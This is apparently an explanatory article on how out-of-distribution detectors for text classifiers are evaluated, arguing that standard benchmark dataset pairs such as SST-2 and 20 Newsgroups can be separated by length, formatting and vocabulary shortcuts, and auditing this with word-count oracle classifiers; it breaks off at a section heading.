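# Text out-of-distribution benchmarks whose dataset pairs can be told apart by length, wording or formatting

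## How detectors of unfamiliar text are tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In natural language processing, the model is usually a text classifier, such as a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, or questions by the type of answer required. Researchers call the dataset the classifier was trained on the in-distribution (ID) set. To test a detector, they take ID texts that the classifier has not seen, add texts from another dataset (the OOD set), and measure how well the detector tells the two groups apart. In many commonly used pairs of datasets, the texts differ in length, vocabulary or layout as well as in subject, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

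### Why a classifier should sometimes abstain

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A sentiment classifier that receives a post about motorcycle repair will still output "positive" or "negative", possibly with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They worried that a medical diagnosis model, for example, could be confidently wrong about patients it should have referred to a human.

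Developers train a dialogue system on a finite list of user intentions, but users then ask for things that are not on the list, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out. If a detector catches such a request, the system can decline to answer, ask a person, or pass the request to a model built for another task. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) mentions the last option.

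### From a text to a verdict

A detector reduces each text x to one number, the score s(x), and compares it with a threshold γ. If high scores mean "abnormal", the detector flags x when s(x) > γ and otherwise passes it to the classifier. (Some papers treat low scores as abnormal, which is equivalent after a sign change.) Most detectors have no OOD texts to learn from because, as Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, nobody can realistically model how a stream of text will change. Developers therefore set the threshold using only ID texts. According to Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, the convention is to choose a threshold that lets a large share of those texts, such as 95%, pass.

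Four scores are common in research on detecting unfamiliar text. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Softmax, the classifier's last step, converts its raw outputs into class probabilities that add up to one. MSP is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value is treated as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline because out-of-distribution inputs tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified in-distribution inputs, even when both values are misleadingly high.

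Perplexity requires a language model, which estimates the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, continued the training of the language model GPT-2 on the ID set and then scored new texts with it. For a text of T tokens the perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

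which rises as the tokens become less probable. (They write it without the minus sign, so that their score runs the other way.) Dividing by T matters here: when they scored texts by the probability of the whole sequence instead, the result was highly sensitive to length.

The other two scores measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents texts internally. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean embedding μ_c of the ID texts in each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the embeddings spread around those means. The score of a text with embedding h is the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes. Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ID texts vary a lot.

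In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun and colleagues (2022) scale all embeddings to unit length and measure the distance from a new input to its k-th closest ID example, for a fixed k. A large distance means the input is probably unfamiliar. This nearest-neighbour score doesn't require each class to form a bell-shaped cloud.

### How researchers grade a detector

Suppose five ID texts receive abnormality scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, and five OOD texts receive 35, 60, 80, 95 and 99. The scores overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

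The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of OOD texts caught against the share of ID texts flagged by mistake. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD text gets a more abnormal score than a random ID text. The example has 25 such pairings. The OOD text at 35 scores higher than three ID texts, the ones at 60 and 80 score higher than four each, and the ones at 95 and 99 score higher than all five. The OOD text therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairings, for an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, though many papers write these as percentages. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which anything above 90% is excellent. They also warn that the AUROC is a poor guide when one group is far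 rarer than the other, as OOD texts may well be in a working system.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD texts that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. In a test with five texts of each kind, the threshold has to accept all five ID texts, because four would be only 80%. If the highest ID score is 90, the detector also accepts the OOD texts that score 35, 60 and 80, so FPR95 is 60%. Had that one ID text scored 50, FPR95 would have dropped to 20%, while AUROC would have risen from 0.84 to 0.92. Real test sets are much larger, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the few per cent of ID texts with the highest scores.

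Arora and colleagues report FAR95 (the false alarm rate at 95% recall), which swaps the roles of ID and OOD texts in FPR95. It is the share of ID texts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD texts. In the example, the detector must flag every text scoring 35 or more to catch all five OOD texts. It then also flags the ID texts at 40 and 90, so FAR95 is 40%, while FPR95 is 60% for the same ten scores.

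Papers name these measures inconsistently. Zhou and colleagues use "FAR95" for the share of OOD texts accepted, which is FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses "FPR" for false alarms on ID examples. Anyone comparing tables across papers therefore has to check which group the 95% refers to. This problem doesn't affect the AUROC, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

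### How other datasets came to stand for unfamiliar text

All of these grades require unfamiliar texts, and the field soon settled on taking them from existing public datasets. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), earlier work on anomaly detection for deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", repurposed public ones instead. For text, they trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews and used two other review collections as OOD sets, one of product reviews and one of snippets by professional film critics. Such a dataset pair can be written as ID→OOD, for example IMDB→Customer Reviews, and called a different-source pair, because its two datasets were collected separately.

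In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a same-source pair, in which both halves come from one dataset and differ mainly in their classes. They withheld five of the twenty subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts, trained a classifier on the other fifteen, and treated posts on the withheld subjects as OOD. Another experiment suggested that when the sources differ, style can affect how easy detection is. Using a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, they found words from weblogs harder to detect as OOD than words from tweets, and attributed this to the weblogs being closer in style to newswire.

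Different-source pairs became the norm for text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and drew OOD texts from five datasets made for other purposes. Transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT and RoBERTa, detected these texts far better by MSP than older models did. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, was near chance. Word counts might still separate these datasets, because the classifier was trained to predict sentiment and MSP measured its confidence in a sentiment label, not its ability to tell a film review from a newsgroup post.

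Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the field still had no well-established benchmark for text, and they extended this selection into one. They required that OOD texts not belong to any ID class, which they checked by reading label descriptions and inspecting samples by hand. In practice, datasets made for different tasks count as OOD to each other, but SST-2 and IMDB do not because both sort film reviews into positive and negative. Four datasets serve as both ID sets and OOD sets for one another, and the others serve only as OOD sets. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same suite with SNLI in place of MNLI. The test-set sizes in the table come from Zhou and colleagues, except the one for SNLI, which comes from Chen and colleagues.

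| Dataset | Role | What it contains | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ID and OOD | Short film reviews, positive or negative | 1,821 |
| IMDB | ID and OOD | Full-length film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | ID and OOD | Posts to 20 online discussion groups, on subjects such as computer hardware, motorcycles and space | 1,896 |
| TREC-10 | ID and OOD | Questions, in 6 classes by type of answer | 500 |
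| RTE | OOD only | Sentence pairs for judging whether the first implies the second | 3,000 |
| MNLI | OOD only | Sentence pairs from several genres, labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction | 19,643 |
| SNLI | OOD only, replaces MNLI | Sentence pairs with the same three labels | 2,000 |
| WMT16 | OOD only | The English side of an English–German translation set | 2,999 |
| Multi30K | OOD only | English image descriptions from a translation set | 2,532 |

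For RTE, MNLI and SNLI, each test text is the two sentences joined together. Zhou and colleagues did not use the translation sets, WMT16 and Multi30K, as ID data because these have no classes to learn. They did not use the sentence-pair sets either, because the labels of RTE and MNLI cover every possible relation between two sentences, so it is hard to say what an unfamiliar class would be.

Researchers disagree about who wrote the reviews in SST-2 and IMDB. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their work on pretrained transformers, attribute SST-2 to experts and IMDB to lay reviewers, while Chen and colleagues say the opposite. Both groups say the IMDB reviews are longer.

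The rule of Zhou and colleagues yields 26 pairs from the four ID sets, with six each for SST-2 and IMDB and seven each for TREC-10 and 20 Newsgroups. Their main results average over all the OOD sets for a given ID set, so one figure for SST-2 combines results on one-line questions, image captions and long newsgroup posts. Uppaal and colleagues later adopted part of the suite and added two OOD sets, one of news items and one of requests to a dialogue system.

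### Background shift, semantic shift and shortcuts

Arora and colleagues objected to what they called arbitrary dataset pairs and proposed sorting out-of-distribution texts by what has changed. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which go with the label, and background features, which do not. In background shift, the domain or style changes but the classes stay the same. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might be given book reviews, where "beautifully" still signals praise but "book" has replaced "movie". In semantic shift, the text belongs to a class not seen in training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system.

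Background and semantic features can affect detector scores differently. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class y given a text x is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y). If background features are independent of both the label and the semantic features, they contribute the same factor to p(x | y) for every class, and that factor cancels out. An ideal classifier's confidence, and hence its MSP, would then depend only on semantic features. A language model's estimate of p(x) depends on both kinds, so a perplexity-based detector can flag a text as abnormal just because its style is new. Real classifiers may not match the ideal, and Arora and colleagues suspect that larger ones also pick up some background features.

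Zhou and colleagues count a text as OOD mainly because its class is unknown, and allow that a classifier may accept a text that differs only in the corpus it comes from. But pairs in the standard suite, such as SST-2→20 Newsgroups, change the classes and the corpus together, so a detector can score well by responding to either change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of shift are present throughout their main experiments.

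This can let detectors rely on what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In OOD detection on text, a shortcut relies on a cue such as length or layout that separates the two datasets but has nothing to do with whether the meaning is unfamiliar. For example, a detector that flags any text longer than fifty words could score well when tested on short film reviews against newsgroup posts. But it would accept a one-line question about motorcycles as a film review, and it would reject a long film review that the classifier could have handled well.

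Published detectors are far more elaborate than that, and several reach near-perfect scores on this suite. A detector could reach those scores by recognising unfamiliar meaning, or mostly by picking up differences in how two groups of researchers collected their texts, in which case the high score would come from the choice of datasets.

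## Length, wording and formatting in the standard datasets

Many differences between the standard datasets are visible to anyone who reads a few texts from each. IMDB reviews can run to several paragraphs, TREC-10 consists of questions, and posts from 20 Newsgroups may begin with e-mail headers.

### Average length

Chen and colleagues list the average text length for each dataset they use. They don't give the unit, but the figures look like word counts. The last four columns of the table, calculated from those averages, show the ratio of the longer average to the shorter one for each pair of datasets.

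| Dataset | Average length | Ratio to TREC-10 | Ratio to SST-2 | Ratio to IMDB | Ratio to 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | 10 | – | 1.9 | 23 | 29 |
| Multi30k | 13 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 18 | 22 |
| SST-2 | 19 | 1.9 | – | 12 | 15 |
| SNLI | 21 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11 | 14 |
| WMT16 | 22 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 13 |
| RTE | 48 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| IMDB | 230 | 23 | 12 | – | 1.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 289 | 29 | 15 | 1.3 | – |

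In 12 of the suite's 26 pairs, one dataset's texts are on average more than ten times as long as the other's. Each of these pairs combines IMDB or 20 Newsgroups with a dataset of short texts.

Average lengths differ by a factor of 1.5 or less in six pairs. These are SST-2 against SNLI, WMT16 and Multi30k, TREC-10 against Multi30k, and IMDB against 20 Newsgroups in both directions. In the remaining eight pairs, the ratio is between 1.9 and 6. The averaged score for IMDB therefore combines four pairs with a length ratio above ten, one with a ratio of about five (RTE) and one with similar lengths (20 Newsgroups).

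Uppaal and colleagues test 20 Newsgroups against seven OOD sets, and Chen and colleagues give average lengths for six of these. On average, the newsgroup posts are about 32 times as long as CLINC150's out-of-scope requests to a dialogue system, about 10 times as long as the items in the News Category dataset, and 6 to 22 times as long as the texts in RTE, SST-2 and Multi30k. Of the six, only IMDB has texts of close to the same length.

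ID and OOD data from the same source have similar average lengths. Chen and colleagues use the five largest classes of News Category as ID data and the rest as OOD data, with average lengths of 30 and 29. In CLINC150, supported requests have an average length of 8 and unsupported ones 9. Separately collected datasets can also be similar in length. The product reviews in Customer Reviews have an average length of 20, compared with 19 for SST-2.

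A few very long posts could raise the newsgroup average while many others are short enough to overlap in length with film reviews. The ratios of average length therefore show where length could be a strong cue, but not how many texts it would sort correctly.

### Headers, signatures and quoted replies in 20 Newsgroups

The strongest formatting cue in the suite is probably the metadata in 20 Newsgroups. The copy distributed by scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has 18,846 posts, which by default keep their headers, closing signatures and quotations from earlier messages. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* prints one post in full. It opens with six header lines that give the sender's address, the subject, the organisation, the number of lines, the distribution area and the computer it came from. The next line names the author of an earlier message,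 which is then quoted with a marker at the start of each line. SST-2 and TREC-10 contain no text in this format.

scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* warns users about the metadata in newsgroup posts. The developers train a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple method based on how often words occur, to sort posts from four groups: atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. They measure it with the macro F-score, which combines the share of a group's posts that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right, then averages the result over the groups. The classifier scores 0.882 on the original posts. The score falls to 0.773 when the developers strip headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, and to 0.770 when they also strip them from the training posts.

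The documentation attributes the loss to several cues. Some header lines appear more often in certain groups. Addresses and signatures indicate whether a sender belongs to a university, the frequency of the word "article" reflects how often people quote one another, and some words are the names of people who were posting at the time. The developers conclude that with so many clues, classifiers "barely have to identify topics from text at all".

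The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Without metadata, the classifier still scores 0.77 on four groups, two of which overlap in subject, so most of its performance comes from topic words. Some of that 0.77 may still come from metadata, because scikit-learn describes its filter as far from perfect. The page's list of "most informative" words doesn't settle the question, because it ranks words by a weight that favours common ones. It consists almost entirely of words like "the" and "of", with "edu" as the main trace of an address.

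On the page with the sample post, the developers train a linear classifier on the same four groups and list the five most important words for each. The list for atheism includes "keith" and "caltech", because a regular poster named Keith wrote from a Caltech address and people who replied to him quoted that address. After filtering, both words drop off the list and "religion" appears. Filtering also shrinks the classifier's vocabulary by about a third, from 7,831 words to 5,316, even though the page counts only words found in at least five training posts.

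These experiments test whether a program can tell one newsgroup from another, so they are most relevant to same-source pairs such as the one Hendrycks and Gimpel made by withholding five subjects. Posters' names and addresses could help separate the withheld groups from the others. When 20 Newsgroups is paired with a different dataset, a program can recognise most of the posts from the first word if they still have their headers.

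Researchers do not always report which version of 20 Newsgroups they use. The splits listed by Chen and colleagues and by Uppaal and colleagues both add up to 18,846 posts, the same as scikit-learn's copy, but neither paper's description of its data mentions headers. Stripping headers shortens posts without removing any, so the total doesn't show which version they used. A copy on Hugging Face already has headers, signature blocks and quotations removed. Two papers can therefore report results on "20 Newsgroups" while testing on texts that look quite different.

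### Markup, case and sentence form in the other datasets

IMDB reviews come from web pages, and the raw files still contain HTML line-break tags, often two in a row between paragraphs. A word counter that drops punctuation counts each tag as the word "br", which rarely appears in ordinary English prose. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, used IMDB, SST-2, news articles and restaurant reviews, after removing line-break tags and double slashes from some of these datasets.

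The usual release of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation. Full stops therefore stand alone like words, and contractions are split in two. Text from most other sources has capital letters and normal spacing, so a program could separate it from SST-2 by these features alone.

The SST-2 training set also comes in two sizes. Chen and colleagues list 6,920 training texts and Uppaal and colleagues list 67,349, though both list 1,821 test texts. The larger release adds many phrases cut out of the sentences, so a detector fitted to it would learn what is normal partly from fragments of a few words but be tested on full sentences. This doesn't affect the results of Uppaal and colleagues, who use SST-2 only as an OOD set.

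TREC-10 texts are recognizable by their sentence form, since nearly all are questions, usually with a word such as "what" or "who" near the start and a question mark at the end. TREC-10 and Multi30k have similar average lengths (10 and 13), but Multi30k consists of image descriptions, which are rarely questions. Checking for a question mark would therefore be enough to tell most texts in the two sets apart.

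Each example in RTE, MNLI and SNLI joins two sentences. The second makes a claim about the first and often repeats some of its words, a structure that few film reviews or questions have. Joining the sentences also makes the examples longer. RTE's average length of 48 is for the combined text, and either sentence alone would usually be closer to the length of an SST-2 review.

### Vocabulary

Words separate the datasets too. Reviews in SST-2 and IMDB are full of words such as "film", "plot" and "acting". The newsgroups include `rec.motorcycles`, `comp.sys.mac.hardware`, `sci.crypt`, `talk.politics.mideast` and `misc.forsale`. After filtering, scikit-learn's linear classifier relies on "nasa", "orbit" and "launch" for the space group and on "image" and "file" for computer graphics. It is harder to say what counts as a shortcut here, because if a classifier sorts film reviews, the word "motorcycle"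 in a new text is reasonable evidence that the text is about something else.

Posts also use a wide range of words. Scikit-learn counts 34,118 different words in 2,034 training posts from the four groups, including names and pieces of e-mail addresses. Each post has an average of 159 different words, while an SST-2 review averages 19 words in total.

Image captions have a distinctive vocabulary and style, with phrases about people, clothing and everyday actions such as "a man in a blue shirt". Uppaal and colleagues list Flickr30K and MSCOCO, two collections of captioned photographs, as the sources of Multi30k. SNLI's first sentences are also Flickr captions. The suite therefore counts two OOD sets with similar language as separate tests, and a detector that does well on one will probably do well on the other.

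Formal written prose also appears in more than one dataset. Uppaal and colleagues trace RTE to news and Wikipedia, and WMT16 consists largely of news sentences. Their label "News Articles" for 20 Newsgroups is misleading, because that dataset contains messages people posted to discussion groups, not items like those News Category collects from HuffPost.

Datasets from different sources can still have similar vocabularies. Chiang and Lee compared word counts and found that OOD texts usually resemble the ID training texts less than new ID texts do. With classifiers trained on news, however, IMDB film reviews sometimes resembled the training texts more than new ID texts did.

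### How truncation and cleaning change the cues

Preparing text for a model can remove, weaken or create cues that distinguish the datasets. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, so researchers cut off the ends of longer texts. Many choose a lower limit to save computation. Chen and colleagues list training settings such as batch size and learning rate, but no maximum length.

Cutting every text to 128 words would leave the average newsgroup post at most about 7 times as long as the average SST-2 film-review sentence, down from 15 times. Length would still help tell the two datasets apart, because many posts would be exactly 128 words long and few SST-2 sentences would come close.

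Removing the length difference entirely would mean cutting posts to about 19 words, the average length of an SST-2 review, and this would make the formatting cue much stronger. In the post that scikit-learn prints, the six header lines contain 19 words, counting by spaces, so the shortened post would be only its header. A researcher who wants to match lengths therefore has to strip metadata first.

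Stripping metadata also shortens posts, and one that mostly quotes someone else can shrink to a line or two. The average length of 289 may therefore not hold for a cleaned copy. In the sample post, the filter would remove the long quotations around a reply that consists of "So what?" and two short questions.

The cues available also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues use RoBERTa for their main results and also test uncased BERT. Uncased BERT converts all text to lower case, splits off punctuation and ignores line breaks, so its input doesn't include SST-2's missing capitals and odd spacing. RoBERTa's input includes both cues because it preserves capitalization and records whether a space comes before a word.

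Inconsistent cleaning can create a cue. If a researcher trains a classifier on newsgroup posts with headers and tests it on ID posts without them, a detector may flag those ID posts as abnormal even though their subjects are familiar. Similarly, Chiang and Lee leave offensive words in their datasets to avoid any mismatch between ID training and test data. In scikit-learn's experiment, stripping only the test posts gave almost the same score as stripping both sets. But that experiment measured how well a classifier sorts posts into groups, and a detector might be more sensitive to the mismatch because it is designed to flag text that differs from the training data.

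### Whether detectors respond to these differences

We cannot tell from the data alone whether a detector uses any of these cues. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence on whether a classifier's embeddings contain information about length, which is a step between the cue being in the data and the detector using it.

Probes are small classifiers trained to predict properties of a sentence from its embedding. With RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2, a probe for sentence length was right 49% of the time when given the standard embedding, which is the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. A probe given the average of all tokens' vectors across all layers was right 91% of the time. Length improved the most of the ten properties tested.

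The averaged embedding also improved detection. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC for SST-2→20 Newsgroups rose from 0.905 to 0.9999. For SST-2→IMDB, where IMDB's reviews are 12 times as long, it rose from 0.699 to 0.976. For SST-2→Customer Reviews, where the lengths are almost equal, it rose only from 0.755 to 0.823. One would expect this pattern if the detector were using length.

But the other nine probes improved too, including those for word order, grammatical structure and the presence of particular words. Besides length, IMDB reviews differ from SST-2 in having capital letters, normal punctuation and possibly line-break tags. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain.

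Detection scores across datasets also only partly follow differences in length. When Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa without fine-tuning to test 20 Newsgroups against their seven OOD sets, FPR95 was zero for six of them and between 1% and 2% for IMDB, the only one with texts of similar length. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the standard Mahalanobis detector had its lowest average AUROC, 0.919, with SST-2 as the ID set, where only one of six pairs has a length ratio above ten. But it averaged 0.991 with TREC-10 as the ID set, where only two of seven pairs have a ratio that high. Length can't explain that score, though the question form of TREC-10 might.

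## Word-count classifiers trained to tell the two datasets apart

The most direct way to measure how easily two datasets can be separated is to train a classifier on examples from both and test whether it can tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds with only a bag of words as input, vocabulary and length are enough to separate the pair. Average lengths and sample texts can suggest which pairs are easy to separate, but they don't measure how easy.

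### How the audit works

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues use this classifier to estimate the upper limit of what a detector could achieve on each dataset pair. They pool the test texts of the two datasets, turn each into a bag of words, and train a logistic regression on 80% of them to predict which dataset a text comes from. They then calculate the AUROC on the remaining 20%. They call the classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled OOD texts, which a real detector never has.

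Logistic regression gives each word j in the vocabulary a weight wⱼ. For a text in which word j occurs cⱼ times, it calculates

z = b + Σ wⱼcⱼ,

where b is a constant, and converts z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that the text belongs to the OOD set. Training pushes a word's weight up if the word is more common in the OOD set and down if it is more common in the ID set.

Suppose the ID set contains film reviews, the OOD set contains restaurant reviews, and training has produced weights of −2 for "film", −1.5 for "plot", 2 for "food", 1.5 for "waiter" and 0 for every other word, with b = 0. The held-out texts are three reviews of each kind.

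| Held-out text | Dataset | z | Probability of OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great film, thin plot" | Film | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| "The film drags" | Film | −2 | 0.12 |
| "A great evening out" | Film | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Like a waiter in a bad film" | Restaurant | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "The food was cold" | Restaurant | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Great food, slow waiter" | Restaurant | 3.5 | 0.97 |

The restaurant review has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of a restaurant review and a film review, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception pairs the restaurant review about a great evening out with the film review about a waiter in a bad film. "Great" has a weight of zero because people use it to praise both films and restaurants, so the oracle can separate the datasets without any information about sentiment.

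The classifier has to be tested on the held-out 20% because it could separate its training texts perfectly even if the two datasets were random halves of one collection. A bag of words can have tens of thousands of features, and many words, such as an actor's surname, will occur by chance in only one of the two training samples, which the classifier can use to tell them apart.

Word counts also carry information about length. If "the" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the score of a sentence that contains it once and 7 to the score of a long review that contains it fourteen times. A classifier trained on raw counts can therefore separate short texts from long ones using words unrelated to their subject. Dividing the counts by the length of the text removes most of this effect.

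### Results on natural pairs

The table gives the oracle's AUROC for the dataset pairs that Arora and colleagues took from existing collections, next to the scores of two real detectors, perplexity from GPT-2 and MSP from RoBERTa. Both models were fine-tuned on the ID set. Yelp contains business reviews labelled positive or negative, and DBPedia contains short Wikipedia descriptions in 14 classes.

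| Pair (ID→OOD) | Oracle | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2→IMDB | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2→Yelp | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB→SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB→Yelp | 1.000 | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp→SST-2 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Yelp→IMDB | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI→RTE | 0.998 | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI→MNLI | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE→SNLI | 0.997 | 0.812 | 0.451 |
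| RTE→MNLI | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI→SNLI | 0.997 | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI→RTE | 0.967 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| MNLI genres (20 pairs) | 0.927–0.994 | 0.606–0.927 | 0.453–0.592 |
| DBPedia Top-4→Rest | 0.996 | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| News Top-5→Rest | 0.720 | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| IMDB→edited IMDB | 0.775 | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Word counts are enough to tell almost all of the dataset pairs apart. The word-count oracle scores at least 0.967 on every pair of separately collected datasets. Most of these pairs are not in the standard suite, but SST-2→IMDB and IMDB→SST-2 are, and the oracle scores 1.000 on both.

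The MNLI results are more surprising because all the texts come from one dataset, with the same collectors and annotation task. Arora and colleagues compared five of MNLI's genres: fiction, government documents, *Slate* magazine articles, telephone conversations and travel guides. The oracle's lowest score was 0.927, for fiction against *Slate*, and its highest was 0.994, for government documents against travel guides. A difference in genre is therefore enough for word counts to separate texts well.

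A classifier with an AUROC above 0.9 can still make many mistakes. For fiction against *Slate*, a threshold that catches 95% of the *Slate* texts also flags 37.7% of the fiction. For SST-2→IMDB, the same 95% detection rate produces no false alarms. Both pairs could be called "separable" despite this large difference, so it helps to report the false-alarm rate next to the AUROC.

Only two rows fall below 0.9. News Top-5→Rest splits News Category by class size, and some of the 36 smaller classes overlap in subject with the top five, as "healthy living" does with "wellness".

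In the edited IMDB pair, annotators changed as few words as possible in each review to reverse its sentiment. The OOD reviews keep most of their original wording, yet the oracle still scores 0.775. The annotators may have favoured certain replacement words, or the reviews chosen for editing may already have differed from the rest of IMDB. The oracle's score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

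### Topic words are not always shortcuts

DBPedia Top-4→Rest is a same-source pair. Its ID classes are companies, schools, artists and athletes, and its OOD classes include villages, plants and albums. All the texts are Wikipedia descriptions of similar form, but the oracle still scores 0.996.

This is most likely because descriptions of plants use words such as "species" and "genus", while descriptions of athletes use words such as "played" and "league". These words are legitimate evidence of an unfamiliar class, as "motorcycle" is in a text sent to a film-review classifier.

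A high oracle score therefore shows that word counts easily separate a pair, but not whether the words responsible are shortcuts. SST-2 and IMDB have the same sentiment classes, so anything that separates them is irrelevant to the labels. In DBPedia, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution classes differ, so much of the separation is relevant to the labels.

### High separability does not guarantee a high detection score

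The oracle separates IMDB from Yelp perfectly, but detectors trained only on IMDB do much worse, with perplexity reaching 0.779 and MSP 0.671. At a threshold that catches 95% of the Yelp reviews, perplexity also flags 70.2% of the IMDB reviews.

The gap exists because the oracle learns from labelled examples of both sets, so it can put large weights on words such as "film" and "food". GPT-2 is trained on IMDB without such labels. It scores a Yelp review by how unlikely the whole text is, and most of that text is ordinary opinionated English that resembles its training data.

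MSP fails for another reason. The IMDB sentiment classifier is 95.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, about the same as on IMDB, so there is little reason to expect its confidence to drop. Arora and colleagues suggest that when a classifier generalises this well, adapting it to the new domain may be more useful than flagging the new texts.

Swapping the ID and OOD sets can change perplexity's detection score much more than the oracle's, since the oracle still has to separate the same two collections. The oracle scores 0.997 on both SNLI→MNLI and MNLI→SNLI, while perplexity scores 0.967 on the first and 0.757 on the second. Presumably a language model trained on MNLI's many genres assigns fairly low perplexity to SNLI's image captions, while one trained on captions assigns high perplexity to government documents and telephone calls.

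A perfect oracle score is thus a sign that shortcuts are available, but doesn't by itself mean that a detector's score is inflated. Among the 12 pairs of separately collected datasets in the table, the oracle's scores vary by only 0.033 while perplexity's vary by 0.309, so something other than lexical separability must explain most of the variation in perplexity's scores.

### Why the oracle is not an upper bound

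On News Top-5→Rest, MSP scores 0.789 without any OOD training data, while the oracle, a classifier trained on plenty of it, scores 0.720. The oracle therefore cannot be a true upper limit.

RoBERTa learned from a large amount of general text before fine-tuning, so it can relate words that the oracle treats as separate features. It also takes context into account. The oracle has a further limitation that more data would not remove, as a small example shows.

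Suppose a classifier sorts news into politics and travel. Every politics story contains "senate" once, every travel story contains "beach" once, and neither contains the other word. Half of the OOD stories contain both words and half contain neither. An oracle that adds up word weights can score no better than 0.5, whatever the weights. Raising the weight of "senate" raises the scores of half the ID stories and half the OOD stories by the same amount.

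But a classifier trained to tell politics from travel would separate the two sets perfectly by maximum softmax probability (MSP). It gives one class a high probability when only one of the two words is present, and gives each class a probability of one half when both or neither are present. MSP measures whether the evidence points to one known class, which a weighted sum of word counts can fail to capture.

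The News Top-5 result is also encouraging for MSP, since MSP's score can't come only from the linear word cues that the oracle learned. MSP's lead over the oracle is modest, though, and a stronger oracle might eliminate it.

The same caution applies to the oracle in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a linear classifier trained on ID and OOD examples using a model's internal features instead of word counts. The paper treats one minus the classifier's AUROC as irreducible error for any detector that relies on those features. No such detector can separate two sets whose features are identical, but a linear classifier can also fail for other reasons, as the politics and travel example shows. Its error is therefore at best an estimate of the irreducible error.

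The same paper reports that the features that best identify one OOD dataset do worse on others. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on image benchmarks by training a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the average AUROC was 0.945 when the classifier was trained and tested on the same OOD dataset, and 0.747 when it was trained on the other OOD datasets instead.

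On unfamiliar datasets, the fitted classifier did worse than the 0.808 reached by a simple score that used no OOD examples. With ImageNet as the ID set, the fitted classifier dropped less, from 0.989 to 0.917, and still beat the simple score's 0.891. Both experiments used images, but the reasoning also applies to text. A classifier trained to separate film reviews from newsgroup posts learns what those two datasets look like, and it may be useless for detecting medical notes.

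### Finding the cue responsible

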